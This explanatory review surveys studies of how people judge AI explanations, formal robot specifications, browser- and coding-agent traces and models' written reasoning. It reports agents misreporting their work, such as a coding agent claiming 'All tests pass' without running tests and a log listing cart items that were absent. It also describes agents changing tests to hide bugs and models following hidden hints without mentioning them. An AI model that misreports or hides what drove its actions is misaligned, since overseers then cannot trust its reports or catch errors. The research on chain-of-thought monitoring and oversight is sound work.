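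Participants were nearly as confident about the unsettled statements (an average of 67 on a scale from 0 to 100) as about the settled ones (72). If we read that scale as a percentage, they were overconfident by about 8 points on the settled statements and by almost 40 points on the unsettled ones. Participants who correctly answered "cannot infer" tended to be less confident than those who judged the statement true or false, though the difference was significant only for feature importance and model architecture. Some of them may have chosen "cannot infer" because they were lost, so their lower confidence may not mean that careful readers doubted themselves.

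A participant could answer wrongly here and still hold a true belief about the model. Many people know that a high BMI goes with diabetes, so a participant who agreed that raising BMI and age would raise the predicted risk may have been right. This is still over-reading, because the chart doesn't support the conclusion. Over-reading does the most harm when a model departs from common knowledge, because readers will then think the chart shows the model doing something it doesn't do.

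### Were the easier explanations more misleading?

Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people understand best are also the ones they over-interpret most. Their clearest evidence is the comparison of the decision surface with the counterfactual. In the decision tree version, participants judged for both explanations whether BMI and glucose were the most influential of the seven factors in a person's result. Neither explanation contains enough information to tell, because each covers only those two factors. Across both models, participants understood the decision surface far better than the counterfactual and rated it easier, but were significantly less likely to recognise what they could not determine from it.

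The researchers suggest that people who have seen a factor change a prediction assume it is the most important one. They also point to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to believe they understand something more deeply than they do.

The rest of the evidence is weaker. Model architecture was the hardest explanation to understand, but participants did not recognise its limits significantly more often than those of feature importance or the decision surface. Participants who understood more of what the explanations stated also did not do significantly worse on what the explanations left out. The pattern therefore depends mostly on the counterfactual explanation, which participants also rated the least detailed of the four. An explanation that looks incomplete may make readers more cautious, whether or not it is hard to understand.

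A note with the decision surface explained that it varied two selected factors and kept the others unchanged. Most participants still over-read it, drawing a conclusion about how those two factors compared with the rest. The experiment had no version without the note, so the note may have reduced over-reading somewhat. Xuan and colleagues doubt that disclosure is enough, partly because every explanation leaves out more than a list of limits could cover. They propose pairing explanations that fill each other's gaps, such as a decision surface with a feature importance chart, but they did not test this.

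Participants with a background in science or engineering did better on the settled statements, averaging 2.74 out of 4 compared with 2.46 for the others, but the study detected no such advantage on the unsettled ones. Participants with more education did better on both kinds.

### What a formal rule permits

Engineers often write specifications in formal logic so that a program can check them. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for rules about measured quantities over time. In STL, the warehouse robot's rule might look like this:

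F[0,20](distance to goal < 1) ∧ G[0,20](distance to zone A > 0)

F ("finally") requires its condition to hold at some step from 0 to 20. G ("globally") requires its condition to hold at every step from 0 to 20. The symbol ∧ means "and".

Suppose the warehouse floor is a grid. The robot starts at square (0, 0), its goal is (6, 4), and zone A covers the squares 2 to 4 across and 1 to 3 up. The robot drives six squares along the bottom row, then four squares up, and arrives at step 10 without entering zone A. Both halves of the formula are true, even though the robot hits a worker kneeling at (6, 2) at step 8.

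The formula also has a gap that the English rule doesn't. It uses the same 20-step window for both halves, so "never" becomes "not in the first 20 steps". The robot could reach its goal, wait until step 21, and then drive into zone A. The writer could fix this with a longer window and add a condition about people, but only after noticing the problems.

A program that checked this path would correctly report that the robot met its specification. Engineers call such a check verification. Validation, which requires human judgment, is checking whether the specification captures what people want. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) quotes the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who holds that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements rather than from mistakes in implementing them.

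### Testing whether people can validate a rule

Researchers who work with temporal logic often describe their formulas as interpretable. For *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched one database for papers from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that claimed people could interpret formal specifications. Three of these cited supporting research from the social sciences, but none built that research into its methods, and none tested whether anyone other than its authors could interpret the results. These findings don't show whether the formulas are readable.

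Siu and colleagues then ran an experiment with 62 adults, ranging from novices to people recruited through research groups in formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. In each case, participants saw a starting position in a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification for the blue team's movements. Blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some plan that met it would lose, or no plan could meet it. After a tutorial with practice questions, each participant judged 30 of 60 cases and earned a bonus for each correct answer.

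Participants got 45% right on average. Half of the 60 specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants answered "valid" more often than not, both for valid specifications and for those that allowed blue to lose.

The task may partly explain this. A reader can show that a specification is invalid by finding one plan that meets it and loses, but showing that it is valid requires ruling out every such plan. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants looked for a single winning plan and stopped when they found one. They also cite older psychological research in which people took longer to process negative information than positive.

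The researchers presented the specifications in three formats: the raw formula, an indented English translation and a decision tree. The format had no detectable effect on accuracy, though they don't report the accuracy for each one. Participants preferred the English version, and several said that unfamiliar symbols had held them back. But removing the symbols didn't detectably improve accuracy, so most of the difficulty probably lies in working out what a set of rules allows.

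Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score slightly higher (the correlation was 0.28), but scores varied widely even among the 13 who rated themselves most familiar. These 13 were very confident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The researchers had already lowered the familiarity ratings of people whose comments showed that they had misunderstood the question, such as those who took everyday arithmetic for formal logic. However, even experts may rarely check specifications by hand, so the experiment may not have tested the skills they use at work.

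Earlier studies suggest that trained readers do better when the question is narrower. Siu and colleagues describe one in which students in a class on formal specification correctly interpreted 89% of the symbols in the language Z, but 79% of the logical implications and 63% of the incomplete operations. Other research on Z found that trained computer scientists fell back on everyday reasoning, especially when a specification referred to things in the real world. Someone reading the warehouse rule might do the same and assume that a robot told to reach a goal will not run people over on the way.

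People can misread even short formulas. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic (LTL)* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024), a talk on several years of studies of a related logic, includes a quiz on the formula F(Red) and F(Green), where F means "eventually". A red light at step 1 and a green light at step 4 satisfy the formula, because it does not require both at once. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study from the same line of research, in which students and researchers judged whether particular sequences of events satisfied a formula. Those students and researchers did better than the capture-the-flag participants, who had to consider every possible plan and choose among three answers rather than two.

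### Showing one's work

Hurley and colleagues tried to improve on these results with active learning, a teaching method in which students learn by doing something with the material. In their game, a robot had to reach a target in at most 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. The 55 participants each judged ten specifications, this time choosing only between valid and invalid.

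A control group answered without drawing paths. Participants in the other two groups first had to draw paths that met the specification, either three winning paths before answering "valid" or one losing path before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, a program checked each path and rejected any that broke the specification.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answered only | 62% | 20 minutes |
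| Drew paths without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing paths roughly doubled the time that participants spent, but the differences in accuracy were not significant. Each group had only about 13 to 15 people after the researchers excluded those who had given up. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations puts the effect of drawing with feedback between a loss of 6 points and a gain of 16. The experiment, which tested only a single session, provides no good evidence that the exercise helps, but it doesn't rule out a useful benefit.

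The higher overall accuracy (65%, compared with 45% in 2023) may not reflect progress, because participants could now score 50% by guessing between two answers. The preference for "valid" did not clearly recur, since accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications. Confidence was again a poor guide to accuracy, as no group was significantly more confident when right.

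The paths that participants drew help explain why the exercise had so little effect. Without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the specification, so many participants were reasoning about behaviour that the rule forbade. But when a specification allowed the robot to lose, participants who answered wrongly were more likely than those who answered correctly to have drawn paths that met it. These participants had understood the rule well enough to find three ways of winning, but wrongly concluded that there was no way to lose. The instructions may have encouraged this mistake, because three successes counted as support for "valid".

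One participant took a more promising approach and imagined that the robot was trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to search for such cases and testing whether lawyers or compliance officers, who look for loopholes professionally, do better than experts in logic. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a method that doesn't require people to work with the formula. A person labels example sequences and answers questions in plain language, and a program works out the formula from the answers. The paper leaves a study with human users to future work.

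### From robot rules to evaluation reports

A set of tests resembles a specification because it defines what counts as passing and permits everything it doesn't check. In Anthropic's example of a test that counts refusals, a model can pass without helping anyone, just as the robot can satisfy the warehouse rule after hitting the worker. An agent's code can also pass every check and still contain a defect. Readers judging whether a system that passed its tests could still do harm therefore face much the same problem as the participants who validated robot rules, and they could make the same mistake of stopping after a few successes.

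The percentages from these experiments don't carry over to readers of system cards. Siu and colleagues decline to apply theirs even to real robots, because people who validate robots at work would know the system, might have relevant training and could face serious consequences for a mistake. Readers of a system card can also take days over it, consult colleagues and often try the model themselves. But it is harder for them to discover that they have misjudged a test. Every question about the robot games had a right answer because winning was exactly defined, and nobody has defined a harmless answer from a language model as exactly.

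Xuan and colleagues' method would transfer more easily. Researchers could show people a table of benchmark scores and ask them to judge statements that it doesn't settle, such as whether a model with 90% on a coding test could do most of a particular company's programming. The readers would often be experts, but the original study gives little reason to assume that technical knowledge alone would prevent mistakes. Such a study should also record whether readers' mistakes favor the developer or count against it. The explanations in the original experiment had no author with a stake in how people read them, whereas a developer publishes a system card for a product it wants people to use. Without support from the report, some readers may assume that a missing test went well, and others that the developer is hiding a bad result.

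Hurley and colleagues propose giving people who review specifications borderline examples. STL can measure how narrowly a path satisfies a formula, so a program could find the paths that only just comply and show them to the reviewer. An evaluation report could likewise print the responses that only just passed. These examples would help readers see what a rule or test permits, but only along the dimensions it measures. In the warehouse example, the program would find paths that pass close to zone A or reach the goal at step 20. If it found the path that hits the worker, that would be by chance, because the formula doesn't measure distance to people.

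## Experiments on records of what an AI agent did

The participants who judged hotel reviews, disease risks and robot rules had something short to read. An agent's record is much longer, because it may take dozens of actions before answering. Two research projects published in 2026 tested whether people who are given such a record find the agent's mistakes. One studied a web-browsing agent, and the other studied a coding agent.

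### A browser agent's trace

Magentic-UI is a research system from Microsoft in which an agent carries out tasks in a web browser, runs code and works with files. The user types a task and can edit the agent's plan before it starts. One side of the screen shows a trace, which lists the planned steps, each action, a summary of each group of actions and the final answer. The other side shows the browser live and keeps screenshots. An icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot, so the user can check the trace against the page the agent was on.

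In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of this system, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. In the first study, the researchers had participants run three tasks at once to encourage them to leave the agent working and come back to it.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
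|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant to the cart | 9 | 1 |
| Find all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site and save them in an alphabetical file | 10 | 5 |
| Work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

These counts describe the person and the agent together. A wrong result means the agent made a mistake and the participant missed it, let it pass or failed to correct it. In six attempts at the aquarium task, for example, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The price also depended on whether the family lived in Washington state. The agent assumed they didn't, and only two participants realised this, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching. Another participant saw that the agent was not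 using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

The one wrong pizza order shows a different problem, which is that the log itself can be wrong. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. Reading the log more carefully would not have helped. The participant would have had to compare it with the cart.

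People can also miss what an agent does when they watch it live. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of agents on manipulative websites, eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and its actions, and often missed actions because the screen changed so fast.

Some results that the researchers counted as wrong or incomplete may have been good enough for the person who asked. One participant noticed that the agent had found five of the six tuna recipes and was satisfied with five. Three noticed that aquarium prices changed from day to day, and each wanted a different calculation. The first study is therefore better evidence of how people miss errors than of how often they miss them.

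### Three ways to shorten a trace

Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive, and most of a typical trace is irrelevant to checking the answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) went through 96 recorded runs of web agents and marked the steps a person would need to verify the result. The average run had about 12 steps, but only three were needed. The rest were failed attempts, abandoned searches and routine actions such as loading a homepage.

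For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three kinds of summary. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation design was a short text justifying the answer, with underlined phrases that opened screenshots. The specification design gave the least detail about what the agent had done. It listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet, each with a ticked or empty box, and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that a family buying museum passes would bring no guests.

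The researchers made the summaries by hand, using a method called Wizard of Oz, in which people do behind the scenes what software would do in a finished product. The summaries followed the agent's own account, so any false claim in the trace that the agent had met a requirement also appeared in the summary. Twelve participants, eight of them from the first study, judged three finished tasks with each design. The agent's answer was wrong in two of the three. Participants always had access to the full trace.

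| Design | Correct when the agent was wrong | Correct when the agent was right | Average time per task | Average preference rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes | 2.75 |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes | 2.17 |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes | 2.08 |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did". Looking at the process did help when a step was missing. In a task about Yellowstone hikes recommended by people with children, one participant found the error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children. But a flowchart is much less useful when the agent takes the right step and does it badly, because the box for that step looks the same whether it was done well or badly.

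The specification design may have worked better partly because it made people read more. Participants went back to the full trace eight times with it, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation design. Several said they felt lost without the order of events. One participant liked the specification design because only it showed what the agent had failed to find.

However, the comparison is weak evidence for any one design. Each design had its own tasks, so the specification tasks may have been easier. The percentages in the first column are also based on only 23 judgements per design, of which 9, 12 and 15 were correct.

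Before each review, participants estimated how long the task would take them by hand, and their estimates averaged between seven and eight minutes. Reviewing the agent's work took about as long, although thinking aloud and typing answers added to that time. Participants ranked the full trace last for preference, but the eight who also ranked the options by how well they would support checking put it first. They seem to have understood that the trace contains the details that reveal an error, but that few people want to read it.

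### Summaries that agents write themselves

In ordinary use, the agent usually writes its own summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. A typical session had 59 actions and a summary with four claims, and on average the claims referred to 9.4% of the actions. A language model given only the summary identified about a fifth of the kinds of action in the log.

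A summary can reasonably be brief, since one that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. It matters more whether the log supports the summary's claims. About a third of the claims stated outcomes, such as a fixed bug. In one session that the researchers checked by hand, the agent had written "All tests pass", but the log contained only searches through the test files and no test run.

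The summaries also resembled the agent's original plan more closely when the agent had departed from it. A reader who accepts the work because the process sounds reasonable may therefore be judging what the agent meant to do. The measure of resemblance is coarse because it compares broad types of action and most summaries contain only a few claims. The study did not test human readers, so it shows what is missing from these summaries but not how often people make wrong assumptions about what was left out.

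### Requirements and assumptions beside the trace

In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had left it unresolved, or a red cross if the agent had found evidence against it. Clicking an icon next to a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant text or screenshot. The researchers again prepared this material by hand from the agent's account.

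Twelve new participants judged eight answers, four with the new interface and four with a copy of the original trace. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could use the browser freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per task, set only to fit the session into an hour. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations:

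g = J × (average with the new interface − average with the original) / s

Here s is the standard deviation, combined across the two conditions, and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate effects. Participants who found an error took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 seconds with the original. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by s, which is about 62 seconds, gives −0.67 before the correction and −0.65 after it. The minus sign means participants were faster with the new interface. The researchers call an effect small if its absolute value is at least 0.2, medium from 0.5 and large from 0.8.

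Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a small effect (g = 0.18). Counts worked out from the published averages show that this gain didn't come from finding errors.

| | Original trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Confidence after catching a wrong answer | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |
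| Confidence after accepting a right answer | 5.0 | 4.7 |

With the original trace, participants who accepted an answer were noticeably less confident when it was wrong, so they or a colleague could have used that doubt to decide which answers to recheck. With the new interface, this difference disappeared because confidence in wrongly accepted answers rose by more than a point (g = 0.85).

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed. A tick looked like the result of a check, but it repeated the agent's own claim. Participants also tended to check the parts of a task that had clear answers, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere. One task was to find which members of Apple's board had not held top executive positions at their companies when they joined the board. The agent named one person, but the correct answer was three. A reader who looks that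 person up will find that she fits but won't learn that two names are missing. One participant remarked that they could check individual facts but not whether the agent's search was complete.

All three effects are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so there may have been no saving. The interval for confidence in missed errors runs from about zero to 1.88. The interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so accuracy may have improved or declined. Many participants redid the task in the browser, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces.

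Zhang and colleagues found similar results in a separate experiment. They built a tool, also called HANSEL, that picks out the pages an agent relied on and reopens them as live web pages, with the agent's search terms and filters still in place. Fourteen people each did four tasks with the tool and four others with an ordinary interface that showed source links and the agent's trace. With the tool, they reached correct answers faster (130 seconds compared with 168) and were more confident (6.05 out of 7 compared with 4.82). Accuracy was 82% with the tool and 75% without it, but this difference was not statistically significant.

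The higher confidence may have been partly justified, since people could inspect the evidence directly. But Zhang and colleagues observed that some participants accepted the agent's answer after checking only that it had taken the expected actions. When the agent was wrong, participants with the tool still submitted a wrong answer about a third of the time.

### Code that passes its checks

Programming allows a stricter test, because researchers can plant a known defect and see whether anyone removes it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short tasks and a coding agent that wrote its code straight into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Before submitting their work, they had to run and pass a set of checks whose contents they couldn't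 see. The researchers warned them in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

| Condition | The agent's first version | Result of the checks |
|---|---|---|
| No defect | Correct | Pass |
| Silent defect | Wrong | Pass |
| Visible failure | Wrong | Fail, with a comment that reveals the problem |

Each participant was tested under every condition once in each of two rounds and saw the first round's results before starting the second. One silent-defect task had no usable outcome, which left 71.

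Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. When they had fixed the defect, their average confidence was only 0.2 points higher in the first round and 0.3 in the second. Confidence also did not match the difficulty of the task. It averaged 4.08 on a task about merging overlapping class times, where only one of 12 participants fixed the defect, and 3.83 on a task about merging tags, where half did.

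Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work worked better. Their ratings averaged 4.1 when they fixed a defect and 3.5 when they missed it. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and ten of them rated their checking higher for the one they fixed. The ratings were informative mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings, because people who generally rated themselves as thorough did not check more than others.

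Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of this difference is almost automatic, because someone who finds a defect then has to repair the code and test it again. The pattern also did not hold across tasks, since the task on which most people succeeded had the shortest average time. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, though these groups had only seven and six people. The experiment therefore can't show that longer reviews would have caught more defects. Researchers would have to set the time limit themselves to test that.

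The participants also wore a watch and glasses that recorded their heart rate and eye movements, but neither measure reliably indicated whether they would fix a defect. Typing was a better indicator, as participants spent 62% of the time not typing when they succeeded, compared with 43% when they failed. They may have been reading the code or thinking about what could go wrong, so measuring attention by keystrokes could easily make careful reviewers look idle.

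### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues traced each silent-defect task from the first check to the final fix. In the billing task, the code had to work out what each member owed from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The counts in the table below cover all six tasks, and the last column shows what each stage could look like in the billing task.

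| Stage | Tasks that reached it | Example from the billing task |
|---|---|---|
| The code passed the required checks | 71 | The participant sees a pass |
| The participant did some further checking | 65 | Runs the supplied example again |
| The checking addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 | Tries a cancelled charge |
| It produced evidence of the defect | 35 | Enters a $50 charge and a $50 refund, and gets a total of $50 |
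| The participant recognised the defect | 30 | Realises that the total should be zero |
| The participant fixed it | 26 | Corrects the code and runs the example again |

Two more participants fixed the defect without a targeted test, which brings the total to 28. A second coder agreed with 75% of the labels in a sample of the participants' messages and actions, so the counts in the middle of the table are approximate.

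Very few people skipped checking. In 23 cases, participants took a further step that didn't address a particular requirement. They might rerun an example that already worked or tell the agent to check its own code. In another five cases, they tested for a sensible risk other than the actual defect. In the billing task, for example, a participant might test a cancelled charge, which the agent's code handled correctly. They would see the right total and have a new reason to trust the code.

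In five cases, the evidence was on the screen but the participant misread it. For billing, that would mean seeing a total of $50 after a full refund and not recognising the error. In four others, participants recognised the defect but failed to repair it.

In the Magentic-UI studies, the information that should have raised doubts was often in the trace or on a web page but hard to find. Here, participants usually had to produce it themselves, by thinking of the right example or reading the code closely. A clearer log would have helped little, because a log of the agent's actions doesn't include tests that nobody ran.

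Participants fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second round, compared with 28% in the first. They were no more likely to check further, but their checks more often produced evidence of the defect, and they recognised it more often. Seeing their first-round results may have taught them that a pass was not enough, though practice could also explain the improvement. Their confidence barely changed between rounds.

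### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues interpret their results as tentative evidence that a visible failure makes people more alert and that a single success can undo the effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a task with correct code came between the two.

Only six people were in the group with the intervening task, and different groups were given different tasks at different points. The difference remained significant after an adjustment for task difficulty, but the result is fragile. Fading alertness doesn't fully explain the drop to 9%. Participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round, so detection should have returned to about that level if the failure had merely lost its effect. The correct task may have made people less careful than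 they were to begin with, but with only 11 cases, chance is at least as plausible.

### When a good sign proves little

People took a reasonable-looking process as proof of a good result in the Magentic-UI studies, and a passed check as proof in the programming study. Such signs should reassure people less the more often they also appear when the result is wrong.

In the programming study, four of each participant's six tasks began with defective code. The correct code always passed the checks, and so did half of the defective code. A pass therefore lowered the chance of a defect from two in three to one in two. It ruled out the defects that the checks could catch, but not the silent ones. Defects may be much rarer in ordinary work. Participants didn't know these proportions, but the instructions had told them that the checks were basic. Once the test cases and the checks had both passed,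 one participant explained afterwards, "I assumed the solution was correct."

A reasonable-looking process has the same weakness. To answer the aquarium question, an agent has to find the ticket prices and the price of a pass, then multiply and subtract. These steps look the same whether the agent found the child's ticket price or guessed it. Seeing the price on the aquarium's website would show which it did, just as seeing a fully refunded charge would show whether the billing code was correct. People who judged robot rules made a similar mistake when they found several ways to win and stopped without looking for a way to lose.

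One programmer avoided it in the task about tags, where the code had to treat upper-case and lower-case versions of a tag as the same. The programmer noticed that the supplied example didn't test this requirement, tested it, and found that the code failed.

Relying on a good sign can be reasonable. A sensible process makes a correct answer more likely, and checking everything would defeat the purpose of using an agent. One participant in the programming study said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that more serious work would have deserved more checking. People at work may know the code and care more about the result. They can also prevent some errors before the agent starts. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) described revising an agent's plan and configuring it to avoid particular mistakes, neither of which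 helps someone who sees only the finished record.

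## Experiments on reading a model's written reasoning

An agent's trace shows what it did, and overseers read its reasoning text for clues about why. If a coding agent edits a test file, the edit could be an honest correction, but that is hard to believe if the agent has just written that it can't fix the code and will change the test instead. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of monitoring as a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute contributed to the paper.

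A reader who treats a model's written reasoning as an explanation has to assume that it shows which earlier steps the answer depended on. If a model writes that a loan applicant's income is low and then rejects the application, the reader assumes that income was a reason for the rejection. A 2025 experiment tested whether people can recognise which steps depend on which.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

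Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, collected reasoning text from two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, on 15 problems from the GSM8K school mathematics benchmark. To find out whether a sentence depended on an earlier one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept all the others and had the model write the later sentence again. In symbols, sentence t depends on sentence c if

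M(q, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁ without s_c)

Here q is the problem, each s is a sentence, M gives the next sentence the model writes, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". The models always chose the most likely next word, so a change could not be due to chance. Another language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were, and the researchers used only the clear cases.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out his weekly total. Participants saw the reasoning text up to a target sentence, "Each sprint is 60 meters." They had to pick which of four earlier sentences would change the target if the researchers deleted it:

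- A: a remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the length of each sprint
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

They also got a hint, the start of the sentence the model wrote after the deletion: "So first, maybe I should find ..."

The right answer is C. Without C, the model stopped listing facts and started planning what to work out. B is tempting because it contains the 60 metres, but the problem also gives the length of a sprint, so the model could still find it without B.

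### Close to guessing

The 80 participants were native English speakers with university degrees. Each answered the same 50 questions, with a bonus for the better scorers. Participants got 29% right on average, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best got 48%. The study detected no advantage for people with a technical background, more education or more experience with AI. Spending longer on a question didn't help either.

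Majority voting helped a little, with the most popular answer right on 40% of the questions. The figure was also 40% on the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same answer (the paper's abstract gives 42%), so greater agreement did not mean greater accuracy. Random guessing would produce at least 10 correct answers on those 25 questions about 7% of the time.

Accuracy differed greatly between the two models. Participants got 37.8% right on DeepSeek-R1's text, which was clearly better than chance, and 20.9% on Qwen-3's, which was worse than chance. Whatever they looked for in Qwen-3's text tended to mislead them. However, each model had only about 25 questions, and the statistical comparison allowed for differences between participants but not between questions, so another set of questions might give quite different figures.

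### Does the sentence matter to the answer?

The deletion test measures a sentence's effect on the model's next sentence, not on its final answer. In the question about James's running, the model may well have reached the correct total of 540 metres a week with or without sentence C. In another question, about the price of 16 glasses, the target was "Wait, is that right?" and the crucial sentence was the opening "Okay, let's see." Without it, the model went straight to stating the total. Most participants instead chose a calculation of the discounted price, which doesn't suggest that they read carelessly. The result supports Levy and colleagues' view that models use words in unfamiliar ways, but someone looking for misbehaviour may not need to know what triggers each remark.

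Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, used a measure tied to the answer:

importance of a step = P(same final answer, continuing after the step) − P(same final answer, continuing from just before it)

Researchers estimated the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer by running it 50 times from each place in the text. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup, and this had no effect on that chance. A similar remark later, about the position of one point, raised it from about 52% to 94%.

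Du and colleagues tested language models rather than people as readers. They counted a step as important if it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. In their main test, fewer than 2% of steps did. They then trained models to pick out these steps from the text. Of the steps these models ranked highest, 55% to 60% were important when the final answer was wrong, but only 8% to 16% were when it was right. Models therefore also have difficulty identifying important steps, even when importance is measured without the deletion test.

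Their results also suggest a limitation of the experiment with human readers. Important steps were less common on easy problems, including those from GSM8K, while almost every response to the hardest competition problems had at least one. Levy and colleagues chose easy problems so that participants could follow them, but the written steps may have mattered least on those problems.

### Text as stored state

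Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, offer an account of how reasoning text can help a model without explaining its answer. A language model writes one token at a time, which is a word or part of a word. For each token, it starts again from the text so far:

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

Sₖ is the text after k rounds, M(Sₖ) is the next token, and ⊕ means "followed by". Only the text, and what the model could recompute from it, passes from one round to the next. The text is therefore the state of the computation, the stored information from which it continues.

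The paper compares this to a person who is solving a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. That person would write whatever helped them continue, perhaps in a private code, and leave out the mental arithmetic done between words.

A second example uses the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can calculate each number from the earlier ones, so it needs the first five to get to 42. But the list doesn't show the calculation. A program that worked out two numbers at a time and wrote down only the second would leave only 1, 5, 42. Another program could add 10 to every number it stored and subtract 10 before using it. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and still get 42, but anyone who took the stored numbers at face value would misread all of them.

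These examples illustrate two mistaken assumptions, that the text is complete and that it means the same to the model as to the reader. They prove that useful text can violate either assumption, but they don't show how often a language model's text does. The paper cites experiments in which researchers trained models to give correct answers after irrelevant reasoning text. It also acknowledges that training on ordinary language may lead models to use words in roughly their ordinary sense.

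### Misreading the text and missing causes

Suppose a model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode. If its reasoning text mentions the postcode once and then discusses income at length, a reader may wrongly conclude that income decided the outcome. This is the reader's error, and a test that deleted each sentence in turn and checked whether the answer changed might correct it. If the text never mentions the postcode, it is unfaithful, meaning it doesn't accurately represent what produced the answer, and even a perfect reader could not find the cause in it.

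Researchers often test faithfulness by adding a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that an expert favours a particular answer. Du and colleagues note that models frequently follow such hints without mentioning them. In their own experiment, a small model judged whether people in anecdotes had behaved badly. It agreed with the hinted verdict in 37% of cases without the hint and 95% with it. The hint also cut the share of responses with any important reasoning step from 58% to 15%, so the reasoning then usually consisted of arguments that made little difference to the verdict.

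People are bad at noticing gaps in reasoning, even when looking for flaws. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that readers rarely detected omitted steps, possibly because they filled in the missing steps themselves, as people do in everyday arguments. Their trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's answer.

### Finding misbehaviour without the causal story

An overseer who wants to catch misbehaviour may not need to know how the sentences in a model's reasoning depend on one another. If an agent writes that it will change a test to hide a bug, that is a reason to inspect the test, whatever led the agent to write it. The overseer needs monitorability, which is the extent to which the text lets them detect misbehaviour. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) adds that a model has to use its reasoning text to complete sufficiently difficult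 tasks, which makes it harder to leave out the important parts.

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) gave 50 people short explanations of answers to mathematics, logic and factual questions, in six formats. With plain step-by-step text, participants located 95.5% of the planted errors and wrongly reported errors in 7.7% of the correct texts. But they agreed only weakly on which step led most directly to the answer.

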